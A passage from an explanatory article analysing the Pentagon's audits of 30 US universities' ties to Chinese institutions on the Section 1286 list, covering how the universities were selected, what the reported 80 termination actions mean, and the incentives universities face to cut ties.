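Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education told Hollingsworth that the announcement implied wrongdoing without offering evidence. She said the council had helped develop the first version of the list during President Trump's first term, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it.

Spreitzer's complaint about evidence was fair when she made it, because the Pentagon said it was addressing "active" ties but did not publish any examples. The Pentagon's October results partly addressed her complaint, since the universities did end relationships with listed institutions. But a relationship with a listed institution isn't necessarily wrongdoing, because the law restricts only what the Pentagon funds. Spreitzer had also said "most" members, which allowed for some remaining ties.

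The Association of American Universities had raised a related objection in February, before the audits, when its chronology asked lawmakers to avoid new requirements that would be "duplicative, unnecessary, or counterproductive". The audits would mostly have duplicated earlier work at universities that already screened every foreign agreement against the old list, though these would still have needed to check for the institutions added in July. Universities that had never done this screening would have learned something new.

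China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of a Cold War mentality and objected to the politicisation of "normal scientific, educational, and academic exchanges". That description fits a student exchange with a general university better than a partnership with a military academy, and the audits covered both.

### How the Pentagon chose the 30

The Pentagon's announcement did not name the universities. A US official gave the names to DefenseScoop, which noted that neither the official nor the announcement gave reasons for choosing those universities.

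The 30 universities include some of the country's largest research universities, such as MIT, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Berkeley. They also include Bryant University, Drake University and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma, which do far less research, so the Pentagon can't have just chosen the universities that receive the most money. The interest in Confucius Institutes may explain why it chose some of the smaller ones.

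Earlier investigations may explain why Duke and UCLA are on the list. A Duke professor co-directed a laboratory with Northwestern Polytechnical University, and Song-Chun Zhu used to work at UCLA. But the list omits the California Institute of Technology, Iowa State and Brown, although the House committee's 2025 report covered Pentagon-supported papers from all three. It also omits Syracuse, despite the professor there with an Air Force grant who published with a Chinese defence laboratory. These omissions may be reasonable, because the audits concerned active ties and a collaboration can end after a joint paper is published.

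The Pentagon might have used software to choose the universities. A fairly simple program could count the recent papers each university wrote with the 130 listed institutions and rank the universities by the total. The Pentagon could equally have relied on tips, on Congress, or on its officials' own knowledge. If it did use software, the selection would be one of the first visible effects of automated vetting, and the universities would have good reason to ask how accurate the software was.

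Political motives are also hard to rule out without a stated method. Harvard was already facing many federal inquiries, including one by the Justice Department into scholarships from Chinese donors, according to Hollingsworth. But its large research programme could also have put it on any list of this kind. With published criteria, outsiders could check whether universities with similar ties were treated similarly.

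How the Pentagon picked the universities affects what the results can show about others. Suppose 300 universities receive Pentagon research money, and the 30 the Pentagon picked took 80 actions to end ties. If it picked them at random, all 300 might be expected to need about 800 actions. If it picked the 30 with the most ties, the total could be only a little above 80.

### What the October results count

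The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October, seven weeks after the universities' deadline. All 30 universities had "fully mitigated identified relationships" with institutions on the Section 1286 list, according to the press release quoted by Harper. The audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some ended relationships with listed institutions, and others were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list.

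A university can end only the ties it identifies. These universities searched their own records and reported what they had done, and Harper's article mentions no independent check. The inspector general's standard requires verification, so to meet it the Pentagon would need to examine a sample of the 30 universities' agreements, papers and visitor records before treating the matter as settled.

Eighty actions average fewer than three per university. This is consistent with Spreitzer's statement that most universities had already moved away from listed institutions, but also with a hurried search that found formal agreements and missed informal ties. A search for the 130 listed names could miss, for example, a defence laboratory that publishes under a harmless-sounding English name without mentioning its parent university.

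It's also unclear what counts as a "termination-related action". Cancelling an exchange agreement unused since 2019 might count as one, and so might closing a joint hypersonics laboratory. A university that cancelled a contract, returned a gift and withdrew a visitor's invitation might have reported three actions for one partnership. A total of 80 actions therefore doesn't show how many serious risks the universities ended.

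To estimate how much harm the audits prevented, the Pentagon would need to know what the Chinese partners gained from each tie and whether they could easily get it elsewhere. Ending a partnership stops only future transfers of know-how, since visiting researchers keep what they have already learned. It may prevent very little if the partner can read the same results in a journal.

The count doesn't measure the harm to research either. An American group might have lost access to a rare sample, an instrument or a good doctoral student. If 70 of the 80 actions ended dormant agreements, the loss to science and the gain to security would both be small. The Pentagon could make the figure much more informative by sorting the actions by type of tie and reporting how many ties were active and how many involved research it had paid for.

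### Moving the work to universities

The audits let the Pentagon investigate 30 universities at once with little work of its own. If each university spent 500 hours on its audit, the total would be 15,000 hours, nearly four times what the Pentagon's two overseers could work in a year. The Pentagon still had to read 30 reports, but that takes much less work than searching the universities' files.

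Universities are well placed to do this work because they hold the contracts, know which agreements are dormant, and can ask a professor what a collaboration involves. This information would be hard to get from outside, whether by a Pentagon analyst or a search program.

But universities have reasons to misjudge their ties to China. One that earns a lot from a Chinese partner might call the relationship harmless when it isn't. Universities are probably more often tempted to end harmless relationships, because keeping them puts federal funding at risk. Suppose a partnership is worth $200,000 a year to a university that receives $100 million a year in federal research funding. If keeping it adds even a 0.2% chance of losing a year's funding, the expected loss equals the partnership's whole value, so the university could sensibly end it even if it believed the partnership was harmless.

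The precautionary terminations may have been excessively cautious. They may also have been wise, since the Section 1286 list doesn't include every risky institution and the matrix uses twelve other lists. Outsiders can't judge without knowing which organisations were involved.

The Pentagon encouraged universities to do more than the minimum and praised seven for going "above and beyond": Oklahoma State, Penn State, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, the University of South Carolina, the University of Southern California, the University of Texas at Austin and Virginia Tech. Other universities could usefully copy these seven if they earned the praise by finding hidden ties or improving their procedures. But if they earned it by ending more partnerships, other universities would conclude that cutting ties is the safest way to please the Pentagon.

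Harper found no sign in the press release that any of the 30 universities would lose funding because of the audits, and he was seeking more information. But Michael warned that universities that fail to meet security standards were "on notice", and the Pentagon said it would continue to assess those that "retain problematic relationships" with listed institutions. The Pentagon may therefore order more audits, and other universities may cut ties before they receive a letter.

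Even with more audits, the Pentagon would still have to check each year for members of malign talent programmes, as the Department of War's 2026 matrix requires. An audit of a university's partnerships would probably miss a professor's private talent contract if the university itself had no agreement with any listed institution. The audit results also don't show whether the Air Force and DARPA have started the yearly checks they had skipped.
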